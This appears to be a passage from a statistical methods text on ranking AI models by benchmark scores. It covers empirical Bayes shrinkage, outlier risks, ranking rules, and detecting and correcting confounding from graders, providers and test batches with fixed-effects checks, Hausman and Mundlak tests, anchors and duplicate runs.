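The new order is also uncertain. The variance of each estimate is $ws^2$, or 2.77 for A and 0.80 for B. The estimates differ by 1.17 points, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.77+0.80}=1.89$, so the probability that B is safer is about 73%. Without any information about the population, the same scores would give A a 62% chance of being safer, so the evidence after shrinkage favors B and is somewhat stronger, though still weak.

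In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this kind of probability to compare six methods for estimating a neural network's uncertainty. They count a probability above 0.95 as strong support for one method and a value near 0.5 as inconclusive. They treat whether a new experiment would show the same winner as a separate question, because its result would contain fresh noise. If someone repeated both tests in the example at the same precision, B would have the lower score about 62% of the time.

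A high probability also applies only to the conditions tested. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, Zhan and colleagues estimated the probability that one method beat another as 1.000 with 50 training examples and 0.019 with 200. Shrinkage did not prevent this reversal, because each analysis contained data from only one training size.

Shrinking scores towards different group means can change the order of models even when their standard errors are equal. Suppose model D scores 9% and comes from a developer whose models average 8%, while model E scores 8% and comes from a developer whose models average 12%. Both standard errors are three percentage points, and the true scores of models from the same developer have a standard deviation of two points. If the analyst shrinks each model's score towards its developer's mean, D's estimate is 8.3% and E's is 10.8%. Model D loses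 its lead because its developer's other models scored lower than those of E's developer.

Whether it is fair to shrink a model's score toward its developer's average depends on the purpose of the ranking. A hospital that wants the safer chatbot should use the developer's record if it predicts safety. A public league table meant to judge each model on its own results should probably shrink all models toward the same mean. Otherwise, a new model from a developer with a poor record has to score higher than its rivals to get the same rank.

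Rankings of hospitals and schools often address a third question, which is how an institution did compared with what would be expected given its patients or pupils. Henderson and Hartman (2025), in *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking*, rank units by this difference. E would rank ahead of D on that basis, because E is below its developer's average and D is above its own. An evaluator who adjusts for the developer therefore has to say whether the list ranks models by safety or by improvement on expectations.

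With pairwise comparisons, the right shrinkage depends on the covariances between ratings as well as each model's standard error. Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2018), in *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage*, give the example of American football, where teams mostly play others in their own conference. A season of results can rank two teams in the same conference well but give little information about how teams from different conferences compare. Their method uses the covariances to shrink all the ratings together, and it predicted new outcomes better than unshrunken ratings did. A chatbot leaderboard has the same structure if its matches mostly pair new models with other new models.

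### Estimating the population from the scores

The example took the population's mean and standard deviation as known. Empirical Bayes methods estimate them from the scores and put the estimates into the formula for $w$. With equal standard errors, the variance of the observed scores is roughly $\tau^2+s^2$, so we can estimate $\tau^2$ as the observed variance minus $s^2$, or as zero if the difference is negative. If ten models with standard errors of three points have scores with a variance of 13, the estimate of $\tau^2$ is 13 − 9 = 4, and the estimate of $\tau$ is two points, the same value as in the example.

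Ten models are too few to estimate $\tau$ precisely. A 95% interval based on the usual chi-squared calculation runs from 0 to 5.9 points. Model B's estimate is below A's only if $\tau$ is less than about 4.8 points, so these ten scores are not enough to tell which of the two should be ranked first. Simple empirical Bayes treats the estimate of $\tau$ as exact, so its ranking ignores this uncertainty. A full Bayesian analysis averages over the possible values of $\tau$, though with so few models its prior affects the order somewhat.

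The case for shrinkage rests partly on a result Charles Stein published in 1956. As *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics* (2018) explains, when an analyst estimates three or more means from independent normal measurements of equal precision, some shrinkage estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the measurements themselves, whatever the true means are. Willard James and Stein published an improved version in 1961, and Bradley Efron and Carl Morris later showed a similar result for shrinking towards the pooled mean. The result does not require the models to be a random sample, so it applies even when an evaluator treats the models on a leaderboard as a fixed list.

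Equal precision matters for this argument. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (2012) notes that the James–Stein estimator assumes equal variances. When the variances differ substantially, methods designed to guarantee lower total error for every possible set of true means can produce what the paper calls "reversed" shrinkage patterns, instead of shrinking the noisiest scores most. The random-effects formula above still works well then, but it needs the assumption about a population.

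That assumption can also lead to shrinkage towards the wrong mean. Henderson and Hartman point out that precisely measured units have an outsized influence on the prediction towards which everything else shrinks. On an AI leaderboard, these would be the most heavily tested models. If they come mainly from large developers and are safer than the rest, estimates for lightly tested models from other developers will shrink towards a mean that is too low, making those models look safer than they are.

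### The outlier objection

Model C had an unsafe share of 20%, and shrinkage reduced it to 13.1%. If a company will not deploy a model above 15%, C fails on its raw score and passes on its shrunken estimate. Some reduction is reasonable, since the worst score on a list probably reflects some bad luck. But the formula applies the same weight to C as to A, even though C is five population standard deviations above the mean.

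Even when shrinkage lowers the average error, the error for one model can still be serious. For a model whose true unsafe share is $d$ points from the mean, the expected squared error after shrinkage is $w^2s^2 + (1-w)^2d^2$. The table applies this formula to models whose measured shares have a standard error of three points.

| True unsafe share | Expected squared error of the score | Expected squared error after shrinkage |
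|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 12% | 9 | 2.8 |
| 14% | 9 | 8.5 |
| 20% | 9 | 48.8 |

Shrinkage improves the estimate for any model within about four points of the mean, but it makes the expected squared error more than five times larger for the dangerous model at 20%. Across a set of 19 models that are each two points from the mean and the one at 20%, shrinkage lowers the average squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, from 9 to 5.1. Yet the dangerous model's shrunken estimate falls below the 15% limit 98% of the time, compared with 5% for its raw score.

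Estimating $\tau$ from the 20 models would help, because the outlier itself increases the estimated spread. If the outlier's true unsafe share were 20%, $\tau$ would be about 2.9 points instead of 2, and a score of 20% would shrink to about 15.1%, barely above the limit. But the scores of all the other models would then shrink less than they should.

Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019), in *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, found the same pattern in 17 Facebook experiments, each comparing between 3 and 72 versions of a message. They treated the original results as the truth and simulated smaller experiments from them. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error by about 15% on average and improved the estimates for at least 85% of the versions. Only extreme versions lost accuracy, and their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

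Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon accept this drawback to avoid being too optimistic about the version that looks best. In a safety ranking, that argument supports shrinking only the estimates for the models that look safest. Shrinkage makes A's estimate more cautious by moving it from 6% to 8.8%, but makes C's less cautious by moving it from 20% to 13.1%.

Shrinkage can also create a bad incentive if developers decide how much testing their models get. With a standard error of one point instead of three, C's score of 20% would have shrunk only to 18.0%. The developer of an unusually unsafe model would therefore do better with a small test. An evaluator would want every developer to prefer a large test, as the developer of an unusually safe model would.

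The first remedy is to assume a more realistic distribution for the population of models. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of two points implies that only about one model in 360 would score 20% or more on a test like C's, so such a score is a reason to doubt the distribution as well as the score. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) used Student's $t$ distribution, which has heavier tails, to model the difference in accuracy between two classifiers across several datasets. They chose it because it allows for a few datasets that are far from the rest. Pulling the estimated differences towards each other reduced the average squared error.

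A small change to the population can greatly affect the results for C. Suppose 95% of models come from the original population and 5% come from one with the same mean and a standard deviation of eight points. C's estimate rises from 13.1% to 15.0%, and the probability that it exceeds the limit rises from 12% to 39%. A's estimate only falls from 8.8% to 8.7%. No realistic leaderboard has enough models to determine whether the right share is 1%, 5% or 10%, so a decision about C will depend partly on judgment.

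A second remedy keeps the estimate but changes the decision. If approving a model above the limit is $k$ times as bad as rejecting one below it, the evaluator should reject whenever the probability that the model exceeds the limit is greater than $1/(1+k)$. With the original population, C's probability is 12%, so the evaluator should reject it if a wrong approval is more than about seven times as bad as a wrong rejection. The evaluator can choose the number to publish in the same way. If understating an unsafe share is nine times as bad as overstating it by the same amount, the best single figure is the 90th percentile of the posterior distribution. For C this is 15.2%, which is again above the limit.

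This remedy still depends on the population being right. A third remedy, limiting shrinkage, depends on it less. Limited-translation estimators, which Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon mention but do not adopt, reduce or remove the shrinkage of outlying results. A simple version caps each estimate's movement at one standard error. A and B would keep their shrunken estimates, because neither moved that far, while C would stop at 17%. The size of the cap is arbitrary, and capping gives up some of the reduction in average error. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a benchmark that decides whether a model is safe to release. An evaluator can also apply the release limit to the raw score and its interval, and use shrinkage only for the ranking.

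### Three orders from the same estimates

After fitting a hierarchical model, an analyst still has to decide how to turn the posterior distributions into a ranking. The obvious method is to sort by posterior mean, as in the example of A and B. Another is to rank the models within each posterior draw and average each model's ranks. A third is to sort by the probability of being the best. In the next invented example, each method puts a different model first. The example has seven models, and the four not shown each have a posterior mean of 9.0% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

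| Model | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation, in points | Expected rank (1 is safest) | Probability of being the safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 7.9% | 0.9 | 2.5 | 35% |
| G | 8.0% | 0.5 | 2.3 | 24% |
| H | 8.1% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 37% |

F has the lowest posterior mean. G has the best expected rank because it is almost certainly safer than the four models at 9.0%, while F has a real chance of being worse than some of them. H is the most likely to be the safest because its wide distribution includes some very low values. The distribution also includes some high values, which worsen H's expected rank but don't reduce its probability of being first.

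Henderson and Hartman give a formula that shows where the difference between the first two methods comes from. They approximate a unit's expected rank by its expected percentile in an infinite population. In the notation used here, and with one mean for all models, it can be written as

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\hat\theta-\mu}{\sqrt{\tau^2+v}}\right)$$

where $v$ is the posterior variance and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The posterior mean is already closer to $\mu$ for a noisy unit, and dividing by a larger number moves that unit further towards the middle. F and G come out at 16.9% and 16.6%, so G is just ahead, as in the table. For A and B the two methods agree, with B at about the 14th percentile and A at about the 32nd.

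The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error of the unsafe share, and it also suits someone who will deploy one model and wants the fewest unsafe responses on average. The expected rank minimises the squared error of the ranks, which Henderson and Hartman argue is the better target for a league table. They also choose the regression coefficients for the adjustment by how well the resulting ranks should perform, instead of by maximum likelihood. In their simulations, this consistently reduced ranking error compared with the two standard methods, especially when standard errors differed widely and the assumed regression was somewhat wrong.

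Sorting by the probability of being best is hard to defend for a safety ranking. It can put a barely tested model first because nobody has shown that it is bad. With equal standard errors and one group mean, all three methods give the same order as the raw scores. The choice therefore matters mainly for leaderboards on which some models have been tested much more than others.

An evaluator who wants to penalise uncertainty can sort by a pessimistic bound, such as the 90th percentile of each model's posterior distribution, which is 9.1% for F, 8.6% for G and 10.3% for H. G would come first, as it does by expected rank, and H would fall below the four models at 9.0%, whose bound is 9.6%.

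### Evidence from AI leaderboards

The clearest test of these results on AI models comes from Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*. They ran 20 reasoning models 80 times on each of 120 questions, 30 from each of four mathematics competitions, and compared 72 ranking methods. One was a Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely in advance. If a model solves a question $k$ times in $N$ attempts, its estimated success rate is $(k+1)/(N+2)$. Averaged over the questions, this becomes

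$$\frac{N \times \text{accuracy} + 1}{N+2}$$

Since $N$ is the same for every model, the prior pulls every model's estimate towards 50% by the same proportion, so the ranking is the same as by average accuracy.

A uniform prior is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only when all models have the same number of trials. If one model gave no unsafe responses in 10 trials and another gave 3 in 100, their posterior mean rates would be 8.3% and 3.9%, which reverses their order.

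Hariri and colleagues also tried an informative prior. They ran each model once per question with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next word, and counted the result as extra evidence. This pulls each model's estimated score towards its own greedy result instead of a common mean, so it can change the order even when all models are tested equally. The next table shows the effect of adding this prior to one sampled attempt per question. Agreement is the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau_b$) with the order from all 80 attempts.

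| Competition | Change in agreement from the greedy prior | Reduction in the variability of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +0.020 | 42% |
| AIME 2025 | +0.008 | 17% |
| HMMT 2025 | −0.022 | 16% |
| BrUMO 2025 | +0.049 | 52% |

The prior made the ranking more stable every time, but on HMMT, the hardest competition, it also made it less accurate. When Hariri and colleagues pooled the four competitions, agreement fell from 0.865 to 0.786. Greedy decoding ranks the models somewhat differently from sampling, and accuracy fell most where the two rankings differed most. As with the hierarchical models of agents discussed earlier, more stable estimates were not always more accurate. Hariri and colleagues recommend checking in a small pilot that the greedy and sampled rankings agree before using such a prior.

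At least one study has compared a leaderboard with and without partial pooling, but it concerns capability. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models and 13 harnesses. For each benchmark, it compared the ranking by raw accuracy with rankings from two hierarchical models. Rank correlations with the raw order ranged from 0.62 to 0.96 for the hierarchical model fitted to all nine benchmarks together, but only from 0.11 to 0.34 for the one fitted to each benchmark separately.

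Shrinkage narrows the gaps between models' scores but reorders models only when their scores differ in precision, so it is unlikely to explain correlations as low as 0.11. The hierarchical models also removed harness effects, and the leaderboard had tested different models in different harnesses, with few links between them within a single benchmark. As a result, many of the estimated model effects were probably so close together that their order meant little. Hardy and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't show which ranking is right.

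They therefore compared both rankings with four outside benchmarks. The pooled ranking agreed with the benchmarks better than a simple average of scores, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46. This is encouraging for pooling, but three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the benefit may come mostly from the adjustment for harnesses. Many neighbouring models in the pooled ranking still had about an even chance of being in the opposite order.

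Their reliability estimates also show how much shrinkage a ranking of models can require. For models in general harnesses, the coefficient was 0.84 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks. Used as shrinkage weights, these coefficients would keep 84% of each log-odds gap between models on the first benchmark and 15% on the second. For a fixed combination of model and harness, the coefficients were all above 0.93, so someone choosing a complete system would need very little shrinkage.

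A leaderboard can also correct for luck without changing the order of the models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) study the winner's curse, the tendency of the top score on a list to be too high because the top model was probably lucky as well as good. They repeatedly draw a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark, rank the models again and measure how much the score in each position exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark. They then rescale this excess and subtract it from the published score in that position. Empirical Bayes shrinks each model's score according to its standard error, whereas this correction depends only on the model's position on the list.

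On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, two of 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%, and the correction lowered both scores to 78.3%. Their chances of coming first in the redrawn benchmarks were 30.5% and 29.0%, and the third entry's chance was 26.4%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the correction. In a check on 14 benchmarks, Xu and colleagues used half the tasks to rank the entries and the other half to score them again. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points.

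These figures assume the tasks were drawn at random. For a claim about exactly these 500 tasks, only variation between runs could make the winner look too good. On a safety benchmark with random items, the same bias would make the lowest unsafe share too low.

No safety benchmark appears to publish its ranking both with and without shrinkage of the models' scores. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranks six models by their raw rate of harmful responses, as is typical. Across 12 wordings of the grader's instructions, models in the middle changed position, but the safest and least safe almost never did. Because all six models faced the same requests, shrinking their scores towards a common mean would probably keep their order and bring the middle models' estimates even closer together. Shrinking each score towards the mean for that model's developer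 could change the order. Readers can compare rankings with and without shrinkage if a benchmark publishes each model's rate of harmful responses with a standard error, but many leaderboards publish only the rate.

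## When models were tested under different conditions: detecting and correcting confounding

Most of the comparisons so far put every model through the same graders, items and batches, but many leaderboards don't. Evaluators test each new model at its release, often with a newer grader, another provider or a revised harness, and seldom retest the old ones. Test conditions are then confounded with the model, meaning that they vary with which model is tested, so the scores mix the effects of both.

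In a balanced crossed design, fixed and random effects give the same estimate of the gap between two models and disagree only about its uncertainty. Under confounding, the estimates themselves differ. A fixed-effects analysis compares models only within conditions they share. A random-effects analysis also draws on comparisons between conditions, which is legitimate only if the conditions are unrelated to which model was tested. For graders, the assumption is

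$$E[G_g \mid \text{models marked by } g] = 0$$

The assumption is that a grader's average strictness does not depend on which models it marked. This holds if the evaluator assigns graders by lottery, but not if the newest models go to the newest and strictest grader. The assumption is easy to overlook because software builds it in. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, for example, draws each model's ability and each item's difficulty from separate distributions, and so assumes that abler models did not tend to receive harder items.

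### Two equally safe models and two graders

Suppose models A and B are equally safe, and each has 1,000 graded responses. A lenient grader marks 10% of either model's responses unsafe, and a strict grader marks 18%. The lenient grader handled 90% of A's responses, and the strict grader handled 90% of B's.

| | Lenient grader | Strict grader | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 of 900 (10%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 10.8% |
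| Model B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 162 of 900 (18%) | 17.2% |

The raw gap is 6.4 points, with a usual 95% interval of about 3.4 to 9.4 points. A leaderboard that ignored the graders would therefore show a clear difference between two equally safe models.

The table contains two kinds of evidence about the gap. The within-grader contrast compares the models under the same grader, and it is zero for both graders. The between-grader contrast compares the graders' overall unsafe rates. The strict grader's rate was 8 percentage points higher, and B's share of the responses it graded was 80 points higher. If the graders were equally strict, B's unsafe rate would have to be $8/0.8 = 10$ points higher than A's.

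A random-effects analysis combines the two contrasts, weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat d = w\,\hat d_{\text{between}} + (1-w)\,\hat d_{\text{within}}, \qquad w = \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{within}}+V_{\text{between}}}$$

A single grade, scored as 0 or 100, has a variance of about 1,188 here. The gap under one grader therefore has a variance of $1188\,(1/900+1/100) = 13.2$, and averaging the two gaps halves that to 6.6. If graders' strictness has a standard deviation of 4 points, the between-grader contrast has a variance of

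$$\frac{2\times 4^2 + 2\times 1188/1000}{0.8^2} \approx 53.7$$

The weight $w$ is then 0.11, and the estimated gap is about 1.1 points. The next table shows how the estimate depends on the assumed standard deviation.

| Analysis | Weight on the between-grader contrast | Estimated gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap, no grader effect | 64% | 6.4 |
| Random grader effect, SD 1 | 49% | 4.9 |
| Random grader effect, SD 2 | 29% | 2.9 |
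| Random grader effect, SD 4 | 11% | 1.1 |
| Random grader effect, SD 8 | 3% | 0.3 |
| Fixed grader effect | 0% | 0 |

Random effects with a realistic standard deviation (SD) do little harm in this example. The 95% margin is nearly 5 points for both the fixed analysis and the random one with an SD of 4, so neither would show a significant difference. With ten times as many responses in every cell, the within-grader contrast is precise enough to bring the random-effects estimate down to about 0.1 points. The harm comes from leaving the grader out of the analysis, or from using a prior that allows graders to differ by only a point or so.

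### When each model meets only one grader

Now suppose the lenient grader marked all of A's responses and the strict grader all of B's. A scores 10% and B scores 18%, and the gap is

$$(M_B - M_A) + (G_{\text{strict}} - G_{\text{lenient}}) = 8$$

A fixed-effects analysis can't separate the difference between the models from the difference between the graders. The models could differ by 8 points and the graders by none, or the reverse, and every split of the 8 points fits the data equally well. Most software drops one of the two terms, sometimes with only a brief warning, and an evaluator who misses the warning may read the remaining coefficient as the difference between the models.

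The random-effects analysis can still estimate the gap. With no within-grader comparison available, it relies entirely on the between-grader comparison and gives 8 points, the same as the raw gap. With a grader standard deviation of 4 points, the margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{2\times 16 + 2.4} \approx 11.5$ points, and unlimited responses would reduce it only to 11.1. The interval runs from about -3.5 to 19.5 points and correctly includes zero.

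The interval includes zero only because the analysis uses a standard deviation of 4 points between graders. That figure must come from a pilot or a prior, because the two graders never marked the same model and their scores can't show how much graders differ. With an assumed standard deviation of 1 point, the interval would run from about 4 to 12 and wrongly show that A is safer.

The centre of the interval also depends on the lottery assumption. If A's developer tried two graders from this population and reported the more lenient one's scores, A would gain about 4.5 points on average over a model scored by the other grader. The random-effects interval would be off-centre by the same amount, and no one could detect this from the scores.

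Partial pooling of the AI models' scores adds an assumption about how much those scores vary. A hierarchical model that also gives the AI models a standard deviation of 4 points would attribute about 3.9 of the 8 points to them and most of the rest to the graders. That split comes entirely from the prior. Supporters of removal by design would say that the evaluator should have had both graders mark some of both models' responses, and the algebra supports this.

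### Conditions that follow the model

The lottery assumption would be reasonable if batches differed only by accident. There is evidence that some differences are tied to the model.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tested several open models through different providers, the companies that host models and answer requests to them. Its *Why benchmarking is hard* calls provider faults the biggest source of evaluation errors. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, returned empty responses or cut answers short. One didn't receive the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason, so the model's three reasoning levels performed alike. Providers were noticeably worse at serving the newer GLM-4.6 than the established Qwen3, and Epoch AI says other new releases also arrive with bugs that providers fix over time. Models tested in their first week will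 therefore tend to be served under worse conditions than they would be later. A random effect for provider or date wouldn't remove the resulting bias if no older model was rerun alongside the new ones.

The interface to a model also affects its score. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on Tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one, and OpenAI reports a difference of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified. Both figures come from developers with a reason to promote their own interface.

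Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers. On a safety benchmark, a faulty provider could instead raise a model's ranking, because a grader may well mark an empty or truncated response as safe.

The computer an agent works on is another test condition. Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran one Claude model in the same harness on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six resource settings. Its *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement of each task's recommended resources. Up to about three times the recommended level, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of runs, while the change in the success rate was within noise. Beyond that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points, because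 the agent could now use approaches that needed more memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 points.

These are main effects, so they would cancel if every model had the same limits. But Anthropic also gives a reason to expect an interaction between model and resource limits. On a task that requires fitting a statistical network, some models first install large software libraries and run out of memory under tight limits, while others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. The size of the resource effect also varied among Anthropic's own models. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points until the evaluator has documented and matched the configurations. That threshold seems sensible when resources differ moderately, but it is too low for comparing strict with unlimited settings, where the effect reached 6 points.

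Researchers sometimes test models under different conditions because they can't access them all in the same way. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, compared four language-model graders with a panel of counselling experts on 18 simulated sessions in Japanese. They ran GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 through the providers' APIs. Their account didn't have API access to Claude Fable 5, so they ran it through a Claude Code subscription with the tools and coding instructions switched off. On a five-point scale, the average distance from the experts was 0.60 for Opus, 0.76 for Fable, 1.04 for GPT and 1.21 for Gemini.

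Kiuchi and colleagues say that Fable's identity "cannot be separated from its Claude Code pathway". This is the same problem as having one grader per model. Fable may have placed second because of the model, the pathway or both. They therefore make claims only about "configured systems", which is correct, though less useful to a reader who accesses Fable another way. Running Opus through Claude Code as well would have let them estimate the pathway's effect.

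### Checking whether the models are connected

The simplest check needs no scores. The evaluator draws up a table of models by conditions and marks which model met which condition.

| Model | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | tested | | |
| B | tested | tested | |
| C | | tested | |
| D | | | tested |
| E | | | tested |

Two models are connected if a chain of shared conditions links them. Suppose models A and B were tested in batch 1, B and C in batch 2, and D and E in batch 3. A and C are connected through B, so the gap between them is the gap between A and B in batch 1 plus the gap between B and C in batch 2. The batch effects cancel because each of these two gaps is measured within a single batch. D and E are connected only to each other, so a fixed-effects analysis can rank A, B and C, and separately D and E, but it can't rank all five together. Testing B in batch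 3 as well would connect them all.

A connection can be too weak to be useful. With 1,000 responses per cell, as in the earlier example, the gap between A and C has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If B has 50 responses in each batch, the standard error rises to about 7 points. The chain also assumes that the difference between batches is the same for every model, so each link adds a risk that an interaction will distort the result. Weak links are one reason the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's adjusted rankings for individual benchmarks were so uncertain.

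Conditions often change together. If the evaluator replaced her grader and her provider on the same day, she should give each combination of the two its own column. If that leaves the table disconnected, she can use separate terms for grader and provider, but she must then assume that their effects are additive.

### Hausman's and Mundlak's comparisons

Economists face the same choice when they study firms or people over several years. In 1978, Jerry Hausman proposed a test based on comparing the two estimates. If the conditions really are unrelated to which model was tested, the fixed-effects and random-effects estimates should differ only by chance. For a gap between two models, the statistic is

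$$H = \frac{(\hat d_{\text{fixed}} - \hat d_{\text{random}})^2}{V_{\text{fixed}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

which follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom if the assumption holds. In the example with overlapping graders, $H = (0-1.09)^2/(6.60-5.88) \approx 1.7$, so $p$ is about 0.20 and the test does not detect the confounding.

The Hausman test had little chance of detecting the confounding with only two graders. Even under a fair lottery, there was a 50% chance that the stricter grader would mostly mark B's responses. With unlimited responses, $p$ would only have fallen to about 0.16. If the evaluator had spread the same 2,000 responses over 20 graders, ten lenient and ten strict, with the same imbalance, $p$ would have been about 0.01. Most panels have only a few graders, so a non-significant Hausman test is weak evidence that random effects are safe. When each model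 has been marked by only one grader, there is no fixed-effects estimate, so the test can't be run.

Also in 1978, Yair Mundlak showed how to build the comparison into the random-effects analysis. The analyst adds the share of each grader's responses that came from model B as a predictor. This share is 10% for the lenient grader and 90% for the strict one. The coefficient on the model then equals the within-grader estimate of the gap between the models, which is zero. The coefficient on the share equals the between-grader estimate of that gap minus the within-grader estimate, which is 10 points here, with a standard error of about 8.

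This version gives the evaluator a corrected estimate as well as a warning, and it still lets her estimate how much graders vary. With more than two models, she needs a share for all but one of them, which generally takes more graders than models, and benchmarks usually have far fewer. She can instead add one summary for each grader, such as the average release date of the models it marked, to check whether stricter graders tended to get newer models.

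### Anchors

An anchor model is an unchanged model that the evaluator reruns in every batch. If its score changes by more than chance would explain, something about the batch has changed.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, did something similar when it replaced its evaluation software. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes five models that METR ran on both the old and new software with the same tasks.

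| Model | Old system, minutes | New system, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The differences are small compared with the intervals around these estimates. But a more sensitive test, which paired results by task, showed that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old system. METR thinks these two models were somewhat sensitive to the old system's prompts and agent software. On an expanded set of tasks, o3 scored about the same on both systems.

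The table shows the risk of relying on a single anchor. An evaluator with only GPT-4o as an anchor would multiply every result from the new system by 9.2/6.0 to make it comparable with results from the old one. This would raise Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 164 to about 250 minutes, further from the 122 minutes measured on the old system.

If batches affect models differently, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{MB}$, and $k$ anchors link two models from different batches, the interactions add a variance of

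$$2\sigma_{MB}^2\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

to the gap between them. For an interaction of 2 points, that alone gives a margin of 7.8 points with one anchor and 6.1 with five. No number of anchors brings it below 5.5, because anchors reveal the typical shift between batches and not the particular shift for the two models being compared. Anchors should also resemble the models they link. An old, weak model may fail to register a memory limit that cripples a newer agent.

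The equivalent for graders is to have each version mark the same stored responses. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models mark 977 Portuguese essays written by students, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five of the version changes studied shifted the average mark. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered it by 133 points, while replacing one version of Amazon's Nova Lite with the next raised it by 125.

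Having both versions mark the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays. So the evaluator should make the anchor set large enough to detect the smallest shift that could change her models' ranking. On a safety benchmark, she should also include plenty of borderline responses, because those are the ones graders disagree on.

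### Duplicate runs and logs

A null test enters the same model twice under two labels. The true difference is zero, so any gap beyond ordinary noise comes from the evaluation. Anand's check for false positives was a null test, but both copies of each system ran under an identical configuration, so it couldn't reveal a difference between batches. A null test can detect confounding only if the two copies run under the conditions that differed between the real models, for example one through the old provider and one through the new.

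The evaluator also has to know how large a gap chance can produce. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. A model's score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. At 1.5 points, two single runs of the same model will often differ by up to about 4 points, so a null test with one run on each side can reveal only a large batch effect. Averaging ten runs on each side would reduce that difference to about 1.3 points. Chance variation may be larger elsewhere. Messing cites work in which variation in the serving infrastructure produced a standard deviation in accuracy of up to nine points at temperature 0.

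An anchor or a duplicate run is informative only if the model runs again. In Anand's study, the gateway that relayed requests to the graders returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeats. The same fault would make an anchor look perfectly stable across batches. Anand noticed the stored copies because he had logged each response's identifier, and the repeats had the same identifiers as earlier responses. He also logged the model version, the time and a fingerprint of the prompt for every call.

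The gateway returned whatever model name he had requested, so he logged the dated version he asked for and not just the general name. Some graders that reasoned at length returned nothing when he had set their length limit to fit only a score, so they were missing from the panel although the stated design still included them. An evaluator can find such gaps by counting the valid grades for each pairing of model and grader, and can use the same counts to fill in the table of models by conditions.

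### Correcting the scores

The available corrections differ in what they require and in which differences they remove.

| Correction | Requirement | Differences between graders | Differences between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare within shared conditions | Overlap between models | Removed | Removed |
| Adjust with anchors | Anchors in every condition | Shared part removed | Shared part removed |
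| Regrade with one grader | Stored responses | Removed for that grader | Remain |
| Rerun every model | Access to every model | Removed | Removed |

Comparing within shared conditions is the fixed-effects analysis, and in simple cases the evaluator can do it by dropping the cells that don't match. Anand did this when he compared his general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions. In the matched cells, switching to MT-Bench's instructions raised the share of variance due to differences between systems from 4.8% to 8.4%. The mismatch had exaggerated this increase, which was from 4.5% to 9.1% in the unmatched data.

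The many-facet Rasch model can put models on one scale even if their graders only partly overlap. It comes from educational testing, where different examiners often mark different candidates. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies it to hate speech, with a severity term for each rater on the same log-odds scale as the comments and the questions about them. Analysts in this tradition treat a poor fit as information about the raters or the items, rather than adding terms until the fit improves. This is useful for confounded benchmarks because, if a grader's results don't fit a single severity value, subtracting the same value from every model's score will not make the scores comparable.

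Sunkavalli tested anchor adjustment by subtracting each grader's average error, estimated from essays with human marks. This lowered the typical error from 191 points to 167 with ten essays and to 160 with 100. Most of the error remained because the graders also disagreed with people about particular essays. For the change from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the adjustment removed the false 133-point decline on average, and a single use of it would typically be wrong by 6.6 points.

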